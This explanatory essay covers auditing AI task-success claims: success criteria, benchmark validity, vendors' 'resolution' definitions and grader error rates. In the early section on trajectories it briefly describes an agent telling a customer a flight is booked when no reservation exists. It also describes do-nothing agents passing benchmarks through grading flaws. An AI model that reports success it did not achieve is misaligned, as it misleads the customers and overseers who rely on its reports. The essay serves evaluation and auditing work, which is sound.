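# Auditing whether AI systems succeed at their stated tasks

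## What is being checked when an auditor asks whether an AI system succeeds?

Companies that build or sell artificial intelligence (AI) systems usually tell buyers what the systems achieve, often with a figure, such as the share of customers' questions a program answers, software faults it repairs, or machine-written texts it detects. In an audit, someone other than the party making such a claim examines it against stated criteria and reports a conclusion. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) covers safety and security at the largest AI developers. It defines an audit more broadly, as a systematic process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims to give assurance that its statements are accurate or that it meets applicable standards. An audit of task success examines only whether a system does the job that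 someone says it does.

### A refund agent and its 90%

Suppose a vendor offers an online shop a customer-service agent that "correctly resolves 90% of refund requests". An agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions with tools, such as editing files or updating a database, to complete a task. This one reads the customer's message, looks up the order, checks the refund policy, and either issues or declines the refund. The policy allows refunds within 30 days of delivery, requires an identity check first, and sends anything above $100 to a member of staff. To get the 90% figure, the vendor ran the agent once on each of 500 old requests from its files, using a copy of a shop's database, and a program marked 450 of the attempts as successes.

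Each attempt leaves a trajectory, the full record of the agent's messages, its actions and the responses it received. It also leaves an end state, the condition of the database afterwards, which an auditor can compare with the condition the task required. The trajectory can include a claim of success that doesn't match the end state. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an engineering guide from the developer of the Claude models, describes a flight-booking agent that ends a conversation by telling the customer that the flight is booked. The agent has succeeded only if a reservation exists in the database. The refund agent can fail in the same way if it sends a courteous message but doesn't issue the refund.

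A grader is the program, person or other AI model that judges an attempt. Anthropic sketches a scheme for a refund case that combines several graders. One checks the database for a resolved ticket and a processed refund. Another checks the agent's actions to confirm that it verified the customer's identity and refunded no more than $100. A language model judges tone and clarity, including whether the agent explained the resolution.

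If the vendor keeps its 500 requests and scoring method and uses them to compare systems, it has a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring method. One well-known benchmark for this sort of work, τ-bench, simulates conversations between an agent and a customer of a shop or an airline. According to *Counsel* (2026), the grading compares the final database with a known goal state and checks that the agent told the customer what it had to, such as the price to pay. The retail test set has 115 tasks.

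Several steps lie between the vendor's sentence and a customer who gets the right money back, and each can break separately.

| Link | In the refund example | What can break |
|---|---|---|
| Stated objective | "Correctly resolves refund requests" | The wording leaves open what "correctly" covers, for instance when the policy calls for a refusal. |
| Success criterion (the rule that decides whether one attempt counts) | The database ends in the state that the policy requires | The rule lets through attempts that the shop would consider wrong, or rejects ones it would welcome. |
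| Sample of tasks | 500 old requests from the vendor's files | The requests are easier than the shop's own, or of a different kind. |
| Grader's verdict | A program compares the two databases | The program passes a failed attempt or fails a good one. |
| Score | 450 of 500, one attempt each | The average conceals luck, and hides the types of request on which the agent mostly fails. |
| Result in the world | The shop's customers get the refunds they are owed | Real customers, a new policy or the shop's own software behave differently from the test. |

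Errors at these links can also make a system look worse than it is. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in an airline's policy while working on a booking task in τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. The solution was better for the customer, but the benchmark counted it as a failure.

Nor does sound evidence for each link add up to sound evidence for the whole. One strand of measurement theory, which *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) applies to machine learning, treats validity as a property of the inference that people draw from a score, and not of the test itself. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, takes this a step further. Let C₁ be an inference from test results to some conclusion, C₂ an inference that starts where C₁ is supposed to end, and Warr(C) the statement that the evidence for C is good enough for its declared use.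 Then

Warr(C₁) ∧ Warr(C₂) ⇏ Warr(C₂ ∘ C₁)

Good evidence for each of two inferences is not by itself good evidence for chaining them together. Chaining them is justified only if the two studies match in system, population of cases, conditions, outcome and period, or if other evidence shows that the inferences still connect despite the differences.

The refund agent shows how easily two studies can fail to match. The vendor tests the agent alone, on old requests from other shops, and checks whether the database ends up correct. Suppose the shop runs its own trial in December, with staff reviewing the agent's decisions, and counts complaints. Even if both studies are well done, the shop cannot conclude that the agent gets nine in ten requests right and staff catch most of the rest, because neither study measured how often staff notice the particular errors the agent makes.

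Reynolds cites a real example from legal research. Vendors advertised their tools as free of hallucination (invented content), which they inferred from the tools being designed to retrieve real documents before answering. A later preregistered evaluation found hallucinations on more than 17% of queries.

Inferring real-world performance from a benchmark score deserves particular suspicion. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) holds that benchmarks are valuable as proxies for real-world performance, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that they often predict it badly. The report also finds that automated tests in controlled settings often overestimate how useful a system is in practice. In one example it gives, an agent's code worked but needed considerable human effort on documentation, formatting and quality before a real project could use it.

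### Task validity and outcome validity

For the middle of the chain, where an attempt becomes a verdict, there is a more exact vocabulary. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, reduce the soundness of an agent test to two equivalences:

- Task validity: a system can complete the task if and only if it has the ability that the test is meant to measure.
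- Outcome validity: the grader reports success if and only if the system did in fact complete the task.

The "if and only if" rules out errors in both directions. A driving test lacks task validity if the route has no junctions, because a learner who cannot cope with traffic can still complete it. It also lacks task validity if the test car has a flat battery, because even a skilled driver cannot complete it. Outcome validity depends on how the examiner grades the drive. An examiner who passes everyone who returns the car within half an hour will pass a learner who ran a red light and fail a careful driver delayed by a closed road.

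Both faults can occur with the refund agent. Suppose 150 of the vendor's 500 requests fall outside the policy, so the agent should decline them and leave the database unchanged. A program that does nothing leaves the database in the required state for all 150 and scores 30%, which is a failure of task validity. Zhu and colleagues found this fault in τ-bench's airline tasks, where an agent that returned empty responses scored 38%. Outcome validity fails if the grading program checks only that the customer received some refund, because an agent that refunds the wrong order then passes. The same fault occurs in software tasks when an incorrect fix passes the tests that were supposed to catch it.

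When both equivalences hold on every attempt, a verdict of success can be treated as proof of the ability. In practice, they hold on most attempts but not all. If each fails on 5%, the verdict and the ability may disagree on as many as 10%, which equals the entire failure rate the vendor reports.

The two conditions affect an auditor's conclusion differently. The vendor's figure is for refunds handled correctly, so a faulty grader makes it wrong. If the agent can complete a task by a shortcut, the figure may still be accurate for those 500 requests, but it is unreliable as evidence about the next 500. Neither condition covers how the requests were chosen or what happens after the shop switches the agent on, so a test can satisfy both and still mislead a buyer.

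### The vendor's claim or an independent yardstick

An auditor must also decide whose standard to apply. *Purpose of Evaluation* (2024), part of a report on AI accountability by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), distinguishes two kinds of evaluation. The first, claim validation, checks whether the system performs as claimed, with the stated limitations. The second examines the system against criteria independent of the developer's claims. These criteria may be narrow, such as accuracy at the task or unlawful discrimination in the outputs, or they may extend to the governance and design of the whole system. Brundage and colleagues make nearly the same distinction between verifying a developer's claims and evaluating its systems against relevant standards, and their definition of an audit includes both.

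NTIA gives two reasons for starting from the claim. The first is that such an audit is better suited to a yes-or-no finding, because the claim already specifies what the auditor must look for. This requires a claim specific enough to be proved false, such as "correctly resolves 90% of refund requests" (once the parties settle what counts as correct), rather than "transforms customer service". The second is that US federal and state consumer-protection law already provides remedies against false commercial claims, so nobody has to write a new standard for AI before acting on a bad result. Among the organisations that sent NTIA comments, the security firm Trail of Bits went furthest, arguing that audits should assess performance against verifiable claims instead of accepted benchmarks.

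Recent US enforcement supports the legal point. *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation* (DiResta, 2026) describes how the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer-protection agency, has pulled back from cases against AI tools as such while continuing to pursue false statements about what they can do. In December 2025 it set aside an order against Rytr, a writing service whose users could have generated fake reviews. In 2026 it acted against three companies over "Active Listening", an advertising service that supposedly used AI to target people based on conversations near their smart devices. According to the FTC, the service did not listen to conversations, and the companies were reselling email lists at a markup. The proposed orders require one company to pay $880,000 and the other two $25,000 each.

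Under a policy statement that the agency proposed in July 2026, as DiResta summarises it, wrong outputs do not by themselves necessarily break the law, but a company may deceive consumers if it misrepresents how likely they are. On that reading, a vendor that says its refund agent mishandles one refund in ten faces little legal risk if that rate is accurate, but may be deceiving consumers if the true rate is three in ten.

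A weakness of claim validation is that the vendor chooses the claim. If "resolves" means only that the agent closed the ticket, the 90% figure may be true but useless to the shop. If the shop can tolerate errors in at most 2% of refunds, confirming a 90% success rate shows that it should not buy, but little else. The shop needs its own criteria to decide whether to buy.

### The assumption that systems work

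Before 2022, people discussing AI policy gave this kind of checking little attention. *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) argued that regulators, scholars and even critics of AI tended to assume that the systems worked, which it called the functionality assumption. It cited a survey of AI ethics guidelines which had found that few acknowledged that a system might not work as advertised. Fairness researchers often looked for a balance between fairness and accuracy, which presumes that a system has some accuracy to give up. Auditors of hiring software compared the rates at which it selected different groups of people, but rarely checked whether it could identify good candidates.

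They argued for putting function first partly for practical reasons. A product that does not work has no benefits to weigh against its harms, and the ordinary law of deceptive advertising, warranties and defective products becomes easier to apply. They conceded that "functionality" is hard to define. It can't just mean fitness for the intended use, because some intended uses are impossible. Defining it as living up to the vendor's claims is inadequate for the reason shown in the refund example, and defining it as meeting everyone's expectations would bring in all of AI ethics.

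So they classified failures instead. From a database of more than 800 incidents and controversies, which journalism professionals had helped to compile, they selected 283 from the years 2012 to 2021 in which the technology itself had failed and caused harm. They sorted these into four classes, and illustrated them with well-known cases:

- Impossible tasks. In 2020 researchers at Harrisburg University announced a system to infer criminality from a person's face. Critics replied that the only plausible link between the two runs through bias in who gets labelled a criminal, so no amount of engineering could make such a system work.
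- Engineering failures. From 2011 Idaho built a formula to set Medicaid assistance limits for people with developmental and intellectual disabilities. Its builders had to discard two-thirds of their records because of data-entry errors and figures that made no sense. The flaws came to light only after a lawsuit, since the state had refused to disclose the formula as a trade secret.
- Failures after deployment. Police in Las Vegas used unsuitable photographs in almost half of the facial-recognition searches they made in one year, which greatly raised the chance of a false match.
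- Communication failures. The start-up ScaleFactor sold software that would supposedly replace accountants for small businesses. Former employees said that dozens of accountants did most of the work by hand, and some customers received books full of errors.

A collection of reported incidents shows how systems fail but not how often, because nobody compiles a list of the deployments that went well. The cases also predate today's language-model agents, and capabilities have grown considerably since. Anthropic notes that scores on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs, rose from 40% to more than 80% in one year. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) tested models on simulated business workflows with 20 trials each. On retail work, the older model o3-pro failed 62.1% of the time and Claude Opus 5 failed 19.3%.

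Two of the four classes hardly depend on capability, though. A stronger model still cannot read criminality from a face, and a salesperson can overstate a good product as easily as a bad one. In the other two classes, better models fail less often, but a buyer could not guess by how much. Claude Opus 5 failed on 50.0% of attempts at travel tasks, compared with 19.3% at retail tasks in the same test. The older GPT-5.4 failed on only 31.9% of attempts at the travel tasks. *BizAgentBench* (2026) tested agents on long business tasks and counted a run as a strict success only if the agent reached the goal and met the process and protection requirements. Claude Opus 5 had the best result, 64.0%, followed by GPT-6 Sol with 61.3%. Newer models have come out since and probably do better, but a shop that wants to know how one of them will handle its refunds still has to test it on refunds.

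## How is a stated objective turned into a success criterion?

"Correctly resolves 90% of refund requests" sounds precise, but two careful people could read the same log of conversations and count different numbers of successes. Before anyone can check the claim, the vendor and the shop have to agree on a success criterion, or an auditor has to write one for them. Eight things need settling:

- Which cases count. The log will contain spam, duplicates, and customers who type "hello" and leave. Someone has to say which of these are refund requests.
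- Refusals and handovers. When the agent declines a request or passes it to staff, as the policy sometimes requires, that could count as a success, count as a failure, or drop out of the total.
- The required result. For a valid request, the right amount goes to the right customer for the right order, and nothing else in the database changes.
- Binding rules. The agent must check the customer's identity before it pays.
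- The time window. A refund that looks complete after two hours may bounce within a week.
- Permitted human help. If a member of staff corrects the amount before the payment goes out, the agent may or may not get the credit.
- The threshold. Each attempt passes or fails, but the claim needs a figure for all of them, and perhaps a minimum for each type of request.
- The comparison. A rate of 90% is good if the shop's staff get 80% right, and poor if they get 98% right. The shop could also compare the agent with its old software, or with nothing at all if nobody used to answer requests at night.

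### Ways of defining the required result

The required result usually takes the most work. For agents that change records, the obvious method is to compare end states, as τ-bench does. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, had a language model play the customer from a script that the agent cannot see. When the conversation ends, a program computes a reward:

r = r_action × r_output, where each factor is 0 or 1

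The first factor depends on the final database and the second on what the agent told the customer, so an attempt that gets only one right scores zero. In one task, the customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If only one of these is possible, the customer prefers whichever saves more money, but wants to hear both amounts. The shop allows only one return or exchange per order. The return saves more, so the agent has to process it, change nothing else, and mention both 54.04 and 41.64.

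This method lets the agent take any route and word its replies as it likes, and nobody has to judge the conversation. However, every task must have exactly one correct final database, so the test excludes requests with several acceptable solutions, which real customers do make. To find ambiguities, Yao and colleagues ran each retail task more than 40 times and inspected the ones that the agent rarely or never completed. The method also ignores most of what happens along the way. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent might issue a return without the confirmation that the policy requires and still earn the full reward. *A Matter of TASTE* (2026), which uses the same check, notes that it overlooks efficiency and the quality of the interaction. Because the program only searches the text for the two amounts, a reply that attached each of them to the wrong option would also pass.

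For programming, the usual criterion is a set of software tests. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *SWE-bench*, started from about 90,000 pull requests (proposed changes to code) in 12 popular Python projects. They kept 2,294 that the projects had accepted, that resolved a reported issue, and that came with tests, at least one of which failed before the change and passed after it. An AI model receives the issue and the code and writes a patch. The patch succeeds if it applies and all the associated tests pass, including a median of 51 that check whether the rest of the software still works. Under this criterion, as *Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues* (2026) points out, a partial fix, a fix that breaks something else and an invalid patch count equally as failures.

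Since the tests run the code, a patch that only looks right will often fail, and a model can pass with a different solution from the original developer's. But in 60% of the tasks, only one test checks whether the fault itself is fixed. Tests do not measure whether the code is readable, and they are sometimes faulty. The selection of tasks also leaves out every repair for which nobody wrote a test.

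A simpler criterion is whether the model's answer matches a reference answer. In GSM8K, a collection of grade-school mathematics problems, a program checks for an exact match. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models and found that 81.3% used exact matching for at least part of the score. Exact matching takes little effort and doesn't depend on a grader's judgment, but it doesn't test how the model reached its answer, and it can mark a correct answer wrong because of its formatting. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, encountered this formatting problem when they compared their results with those of HELM, an earlier large benchmark study. The two studies ranked the models very differently on four benchmarks that scored free-form answers by exact match (mean correlation 0.25), but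 mostly agreed on ten others (0.74). Desai and colleagues attribute the difference to formatting, because HELM had shown the models worked examples and they had not. The correlations are rough because the two studies had only three models in common.

Open-ended tasks have no single right answer to check against. One solution is a rubric, a list of points that a good answer should include or avoid. HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, uses rubrics that physicians wrote for individual conversations about health, and a language model checks each reply against them. A rubric can cover qualities that aren't recorded in any database, such as whether the advice was clear. It misses whatever its writers did not think of, and adding up the points can hide a serious error, since a reply could score nine out of ten and still leave out the advice to call an ambulance.

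An expert can instead judge the work as a whole, applying standards that nobody has written down, and decide whether to accept it. The human-written changes behind SWE-bench met this criterion because each project merged them, whereas a model's patch only has to pass the tests. But experts are slow and expensive, and they often disagree, which may be why only 13.0% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed used any human ratings.

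Finally, the criterion can be something that happens to the user later. Sher's *Fin AI Agent outcomes* describes a mild version from customer service. The company Fin charges for each conversation its agent resolves, but cancels the charge if the customer later returns to the same conversation for more help. Later results are closest to what a buyer wants, but they take time to arrive and are affected by things other than the agent. The vendor may also see only some of them, because a customer may phone the shop instead of reopening the conversation.

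### One log, four success rates

Suppose the shop deploys its refund agent and logs 1,000 requests. The agent passes 150 to staff and closes the other 850 itself. An auditor checks those 850 against the policy and finds that 700 ended in the correct state. In 50 of those 700, the agent broke the policy along the way, for example by paying the right customer without checking their identity.

| What counts as a success | Out of | Calculation | Rate |
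|---|---|---|---|
| The agent closed the request without staff | All requests | 850 / 1,000 | 85% |
| The end state is correct | Requests the agent closed | 700 / 850 | 82.4% |
| The end state is correct | All requests | 700 / 1,000 | 70% |
| The end state is correct and the agent kept to the policy | All requests | 650 / 1,000 | 65% |

A vendor could truthfully put any of these figures on its website. The 82.4% is the easiest to raise without resolving more requests. If the agent had passed 100 of its 150 wrong cases to staff, the rate would have risen to 700 out of 750, or 93.3%. The shop might well prefer that agent, because its staff would get a chance to handle those requests properly.

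The 65% figure can also mislead. Suppose 120 of the 150 handovers were for refunds above $100, which the policy reserves for staff. The agent then did what the shop told it to do in 650 + 120 = 770 cases, or 77%, but the 65% figure counts those 120 correct handovers as failures. Which figure the shop needs depends on whether it wants to know how much work the agent takes off its staff or how often the agent behaves correctly. The shop can work out either if the vendor reports the underlying counts along with its preferred rate.

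### What vendors count as a "resolution"

Several companies now charge for customer-service agents by the resolution, so they have had to publish definitions of a resolution. Fin, formerly called Intercom, has a standard price of $0.99 per resolution. According to Sher, Fin counts a resolution when, after the agent's last answer, the customer either confirms that it helped or leaves without asking for anything more. Fin calls the second kind an "assumed resolution".

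Silence therefore counts as success, even when a customer is frustrated by the answer and leaves, unless the software detects the frustration and brings in a person. Silence after a clarifying question doesn't count, because the agent had not given an answer. Sher also writes that Fin does not charge when a customer asks for a person, but describes an exception. If the shop has set the agent to collect information before a handover and the customer goes quiet at that point, Fin still marks the conversation as resolved and charges for it.

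Salesforce's own product, Agentforce Help Agent, went on sale with similar pricing in July 2026, at $2 per resolution. In its announcement, Salesforce promised no charge if the customer "asks for a human or walks away unhappy". Martin, in *Complete Guide to Agentforce Pricing Options*, obtained the actual rule from Prasad Raje, who runs the product. A session is a resolution if it meets three conditions:

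- The user and the agent exchanged at least two turns of messages.
- The user's last feedback was not explicitly negative.
- Either the session ended without the user escalating to a person, or the last feedback was explicitly positive.

Under this rule, a session counts as resolved after two hours without a reply on messaging channels, or ten minutes on the phone. The shop therefore pays $2 even if the customer leaves unhappy, as long as they don't complain before then. When Martin asked about someone who closes the tab and goes to a competitor, Raje said that Salesforce cannot see why customers leave or what they do next.

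Zendesk, another large vendor of customer-service software, does not accept silence on its own. For its more advanced agents, Zendesk's *About automated resolutions for AI agents* describes a check in which a language model reads the conversation and decides whether the agent satisfied the request. In May 2026 the company changed how it reports the results. Zendesk's *Announcing changes to AI agent reporting* (2026) separates "verified" resolutions, where further signals confirm a complete and satisfactory outcome, from "contained" ones, where the agent handled a meaningful request without human involvement or follow-up. Before 18 May the headline rate was

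verified / all conversations

and since then it has been

(contained + verified) / all conversations

If the language model verified 600 of the refund agent's 850 closed requests, the reported rate would jump from 60% to 85% without any change in the agent. Zendesk warns its customers that the rate may rise, and it continues to bill only for verified resolutions. But it is also applying the new categories to conversations from up to two years back, so a shop's dashboard may now show no jump, and its past rates may no longer match the reports the shop printed last year.

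Vendors differ on what counts as resolved. In Microsoft's Copilot Studio, a tool for building agents, a session that times out without confirmation from the user can count as "resolved implied", according to Microsoft's *Analyze conversational agent effectiveness*. Atlassian's *About customer service agent resolutions* requires a complete answer, no handover, and a favourable verdict from a language model.

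One argument for counting silence as success is that people whose problem is solved often don't reply, so a rate based only on explicit thanks would be too low. Another is that a fixed rule suits an invoice because both sides can apply it and get the same total, and Raje defends Salesforce's definition on those grounds. But silence may also mean that the customer gave up. The frequency of this probably varies between shops, and a shop can measure it only by following up with a sample of its silent customers.

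A larger problem for an agent that acts as well as answers is that these definitions rely on the conversation. One participant raised this problem for refunds in an October 2026 thread on Intercom's user forum, *Does anyone track whether customers come back on a different channel*. They suggested comparing resolved conversations with the billing system and flagging those where the agent reported an action but the record had not changed. In the refund log, that comparison would find many of the 150 requests that the agent closed in the wrong state. A language model that reads only the text could easily judge them successful.

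The same caution applies to advertised rates. Salesforce reports that Agentforce has handled 4.3 million inquiries on its own help site and resolved 70% of them. In its guide to the site's metrics, Salesforce defines a resolution as an interaction that ended without a handover to a person, and it tracks customer-confirmed resolutions separately. If the 70% uses that definition, it is the same kind of measure as the 85% in the refund example, and the share of customers who got a correct answer could be much lower.

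### Construct validity

Construct validity is the degree to which a score is evidence for the broader ability or result it is said to represent. For the shop that reads "85% resolved", that result is customers getting the right refunds. The idea comes from psychology, where researchers use questionnaires to measure traits, such as personality, that they cannot observe directly. They look for several kinds of evidence that a test measures what it is meant to. A test has content validity if it covers all the important parts of its subject, which for refunds might include gifts and lost parcels. It has predictive validity if its scores forecast later performance. It has convergent validity if its scores agree closely with those from tests of the same thing, and discriminant validity if they agree less closely with those from tests of different things.

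Bean and colleagues examined how well the builders of AI benchmarks turn a stated objective into a success criterion. They started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, narrowed them down by keyword and with a language model, and had 29 experts assess the rest, which left 445 benchmarks. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks, while 40.7% included tasks made up for the benchmark. Of the papers, 78.2% defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 32.4% compared the AI models with people, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

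Only 53.4% of the papers presented any evidence of construct validity, even though the reviewers gave credit to papers that merely suggested their design captured users' intentions better. The reviewers use the AIME, a mathematics competition, to show what can go wrong without such evidence. The AIME does not allow calculators, so its questions use numbers that make the arithmetic easy. A benchmark that borrows those questions won't show how well a model handles large numbers.

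The percentages are approximate because two reviewers who read the same 46 papers agreed only moderately (0.524, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The review stops at 2024 and covers academic benchmarks, so it offers no direct evidence about the tests that vendors run on their own products. Those tests seldom go through peer review and are probably no better documented.

### Putting a number on validity

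Desai and colleagues tried to measure convergent and discriminant validity from benchmark scores. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 17 for capabilities such as reasoning and knowledge and 39 for safety topics such as bias and refusal of harmful requests. They dropped eight benchmarks whose scores varied too little between models or that had formatting problems, then calculated how similarly each pair of the remaining benchmarks ranked the models.

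Benchmarks for the same capability mostly ranked the models similarly, but benchmarks for the same safety topic often did not, and some pairs labelled as bias or refusal tests gave nearly unrelated or even opposite rankings. Reasoning benchmarks agreed with knowledge benchmarks about as much as benchmarks within each group agreed, so a high score on a "reasoning" test may not show anything that a "knowledge" test would not.

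An analysis of individual questions gave the same answer. For each pair of benchmarks, Desai and colleagues fitted one statistical model in which a single ability explains a system's answers on both, and another with a separate ability for each benchmark. They then compared how well the two predicted answers they had held back:

ΔAUC = AUC(separate abilities) − AUC(shared ability)

AUC measures how well predictions separate right answers from wrong ones, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. A difference in AUC near zero means that one ability is enough. The difference was 0.011 between reasoning and knowledge benchmarks, less than the 0.016 among the reasoning benchmarks alone. It was largest, at 0.062, between refusal benchmarks and "over-refusal" benchmarks, which test whether a model refuses harmless requests. This result confirms that over-refusal benchmarks capture a different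 failing, as researchers intended.

Desai and colleagues found that a shared scoring format predicted agreement between two benchmarks more strongly than a shared concept did. In their regression, the coefficients were 0.275 for format and 0.138 for concept. When they distinguished only between benchmarks scored by a language model and all others, the format coefficient rose to 0.526 and the effect of a shared concept disappeared. If a buyer compares two products on different benchmarks, the difference in scores may therefore partly reflect how the benchmarks are scored.

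They also tested whether benchmarks carry the wrong label. They took a benchmark's average correlation with tests of some other concept, ignoring plus and minus signs, and subtracted its average correlation with tests of its own concept. A positive result suggests that the other label fits better. For the accuracy score of BBQ, a widely used bias benchmark, the result was 0.15 in favour of reasoning (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.23). The reason is that BBQ's questions also test reasoning. One describes a man and a woman who often go to the gym together, and asks which of them is strong. The correct answer is that the text gives no way of knowing. A model may choose the man because of a stereotype or because it reasons badly.

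Weak agreement does not prove that a benchmark is bad. Desai and colleagues give the example of the Apgar score for newborns, which combines five indicators that need not rise and fall together. Strong agreement is ambiguous too, because a model that is better in general will do better on almost everything. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) addresses this second problem. When researchers apply the statistical methods psychologists use to study human abilities to AI benchmarks, the "capabilities" they find often reflect little more than model size. Kearns built a method that accounts for size separately, and it predicted scores on benchmarks outside the original set more accurately than an existing method based on the relation between size and performance.

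These methods help less with a claim about a single product. Desai and colleagues included only tasks that a model completes in one reply, so their data contain no agents. Two tests can also agree perfectly while omitting the same requirement, as when two refund benchmarks both ignore identity checks. The shop learns more by taking a few hundred of its own requests and comparing the vendor's verdicts with the refunds that customers actually received.

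### Who chose the objective

Even a criterion that everyone applies correctly can rest on a disputable choice of target. In the standard example, US health systems used software to pick out patients who would benefit from extra care. Its developers had trained it to predict what each patient would cost, assuming that expensive patients are the ones in need. In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues showed in *Science* that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. The health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the software predicted lower costs for them.

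The software predicted costs well. An auditor who took cost as the objective would have passed it, while one who measured need by the number of chronic illnesses would have found a serious fault. One objection is that the audit therefore can't settle whether the software succeeded, because the result depends on a value judgement that the auditor has no special authority to make. "Need" could also mean the risk of getting worse, or how much a patient would gain from the extra care, and each definition would select different people. Similarly, a shop's finance department may want the refund agent to keep payments low, while its customers want it to pay what they are owed.

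The usual reply is that an audit can at least report who chose the proxy, when and why, and how the result would change under the alternatives. This gives the people affected something specific to dispute, although it does not settle which proxy to use, and the reasons a company gives afterwards may not be the ones it acted on. With the health-care software, a sentence saying that the developers had used cost as a proxy for need and a table of illness by score would have been enough to start the argument years earlier.

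A vendor can supply much of this itself, as Zendesk did with its change of May 2026. It published both formulas and the date of the switch, and explained that the old categories predated agents that act on their own and left customers unsure what they were paying for. Its dashboard shows contained resolutions separately from verified ones, so a buyer who thinks the new rate is too generous can still calculate the old one.

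## How often does a test mark an attempt wrongly?

Once the vendor and the shop agree on what counts as a success, a grader still has to apply that rule to each attempt. The grader can reject correct work (a false fail) or accept wrong work (a false pass). *Squashing Fantastic Bugs*, an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, describes a false fail in which the correct answer to a benchmark question was "$5" and the grader marked "5 dollars" and "$5.00" wrong.

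Recent audits suggest that tests often mark attempts wrongly. The largest audit found serious faults in about a quarter of tasks. A smaller one examined attempts that benchmarks had scored as failures and found that 15% of those verdicts were wrong. The two figures are not directly comparable, because a faulty test can still give the right verdict, for example when it fails an attempt that a sound test would also fail.

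### What causes wrong verdicts

Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, sort the faults by where they occur:

- Instructions. The task says "sort the records", but the test accepts only descending order by a second field that the task never mentions.
- Environment. The task tells the agent to look through a project's history with git, a program that tracks changes to code, but nobody installed git on the test machine and the files come without their history.
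- Evaluation. The test compares the output with an exact text that ends in a line break, and rejects a program that prints the same text without one.

All three examples produce false fails. False passes usually come from tests that check too little. Some graders search a reply for the right answer, and Zhu and colleagues warn that this can pass a reply that uses "not" to reject that answer, or one that lists every possible answer. They also warn about tests that run code on random inputs. For example, ReLU, a common function in machine learning, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. If all the random inputs are negative, a program that always returns zero will pass.

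Zhu and colleagues turned these warnings into a checklist and applied it to ten popular agent benchmarks. Seven had flaws in outcome validity, seven in task validity, and all ten had shortcomings in how they reported results. On τ-bench's airline tasks, the do-nothing agent scored 38%, higher than the 35% scored by an agent built on GPT-4o.

Other benchmarks also gave scores that were too high. On SWE-Lancer, a test of freelance programming jobs, an agent could score 100% without completing any of them. KernelBench, which asks for fast code for graphics processors, overstated the share of correct programs by 31 percentage points because its random inputs missed many faults. Zhu and colleagues also used the checklist to repair CVE-Bench, a cybersecurity benchmark, and cut its overestimate of performance by 33 points.

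### An audit of 168 benchmarks

Experts had to apply that checklist by hand, which limits how many benchmarks they can cover. Wang and colleagues automated the work with an AI system called Auto Benchmark Audit. One agent collects a task's instructions, tests and other files. A second agent, running on Claude Opus 4.7, inspects them for the three kinds of fault and cites the file that supports each finding. It rates a fault that makes the task unsolvable as major, and one that someone with enough expertise could work around as minor.

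They ran the system on benchmarks that AI companies had used in five recent model releases and on benchmarks from papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference. They left out benchmarks with subjective grading. Of 34,285 tasks, 25.7% had at least one major fault and another 15.1% had only minor ones.

| Field | Benchmarks | Tasks | Major fault | Minor faults only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
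| Mathematics | 14 | 3,060 | 13.2% | 8.1% |
| Coding | 24 | 5,041 | 14.1% | 14.2% |
| Retrieval | 8 | 2,210 | 17.1% | 21.1% |
| Agents and tool use | 23 | 3,337 | 20.6% | 20.3% |
| Images and other media | 37 | 8,330 | 24.7% | 13.3% |
| Science | 15 | 3,233 | 25.7% | 16.8% |
| Professional work | 8 | 1,160 | 38.4% | 24.4% |
| Medicine | 17 | 4,014 | 41.5% | 13.3% |
| Safety | 22 | 3,900 | 42.2% | 15.7% |
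| All | 168 | 34,285 | 25.7% | 15.1% |

Mathematics does best, probably because most tasks ask for a number and need no special software. Most of its major faults (65%) are in the wording of the question, while in safety and retrieval the largest share is in the grading (51% and 57%). Safety and retrieval tasks often call for answers with several parts, which are harder to grade.

The low figure for mathematics doesn't extend to its hardest benchmark, FrontierMath. Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted the problems, some of which would take a specialist days to solve. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of them. A month later, Epoch AI released an update that addressed errors in 42% of the problems, according to its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*.

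An AI auditor makes mistakes too, so Wang and colleagues compared its findings with faults that others had found independently. The best comparison came from Terminal-Bench 2, which tests agents on tasks in a computer's command line. Its makers had spent an average of three hours reviewing each task, according to *Every Benchmark is Broken*, but its maintainers later proposed fixes to 22 tasks. Wang and colleagues set aside four routine fixes and counted 21 faults in the rest. Their system, running on the older Claude Opus 4.6, had found 14 of the 21 (66.7% recall), or 17 (81.0%) counting partial matches.

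Of the system's 24 findings on those tasks, 58.3% matched a maintainer's fix, and 70.8% matched at least partly. These figures are lower bounds on the system's precision, because the maintainers may have missed some problems. Reviewers separately checked 56 major findings from 12 prominent benchmarks and judged 73% correct and 91% at least partly correct.

If 73% of the findings are right, the share of tasks with a major fault drops from 25.7% to about 19%. If the system also misses a third of all faults, the share rises again to about 28%. Both adjustments are rough, because the checks counted findings rather than tasks and the recall figure comes from a single benchmark. But a true share near zero would be hard to reconcile with these checks.

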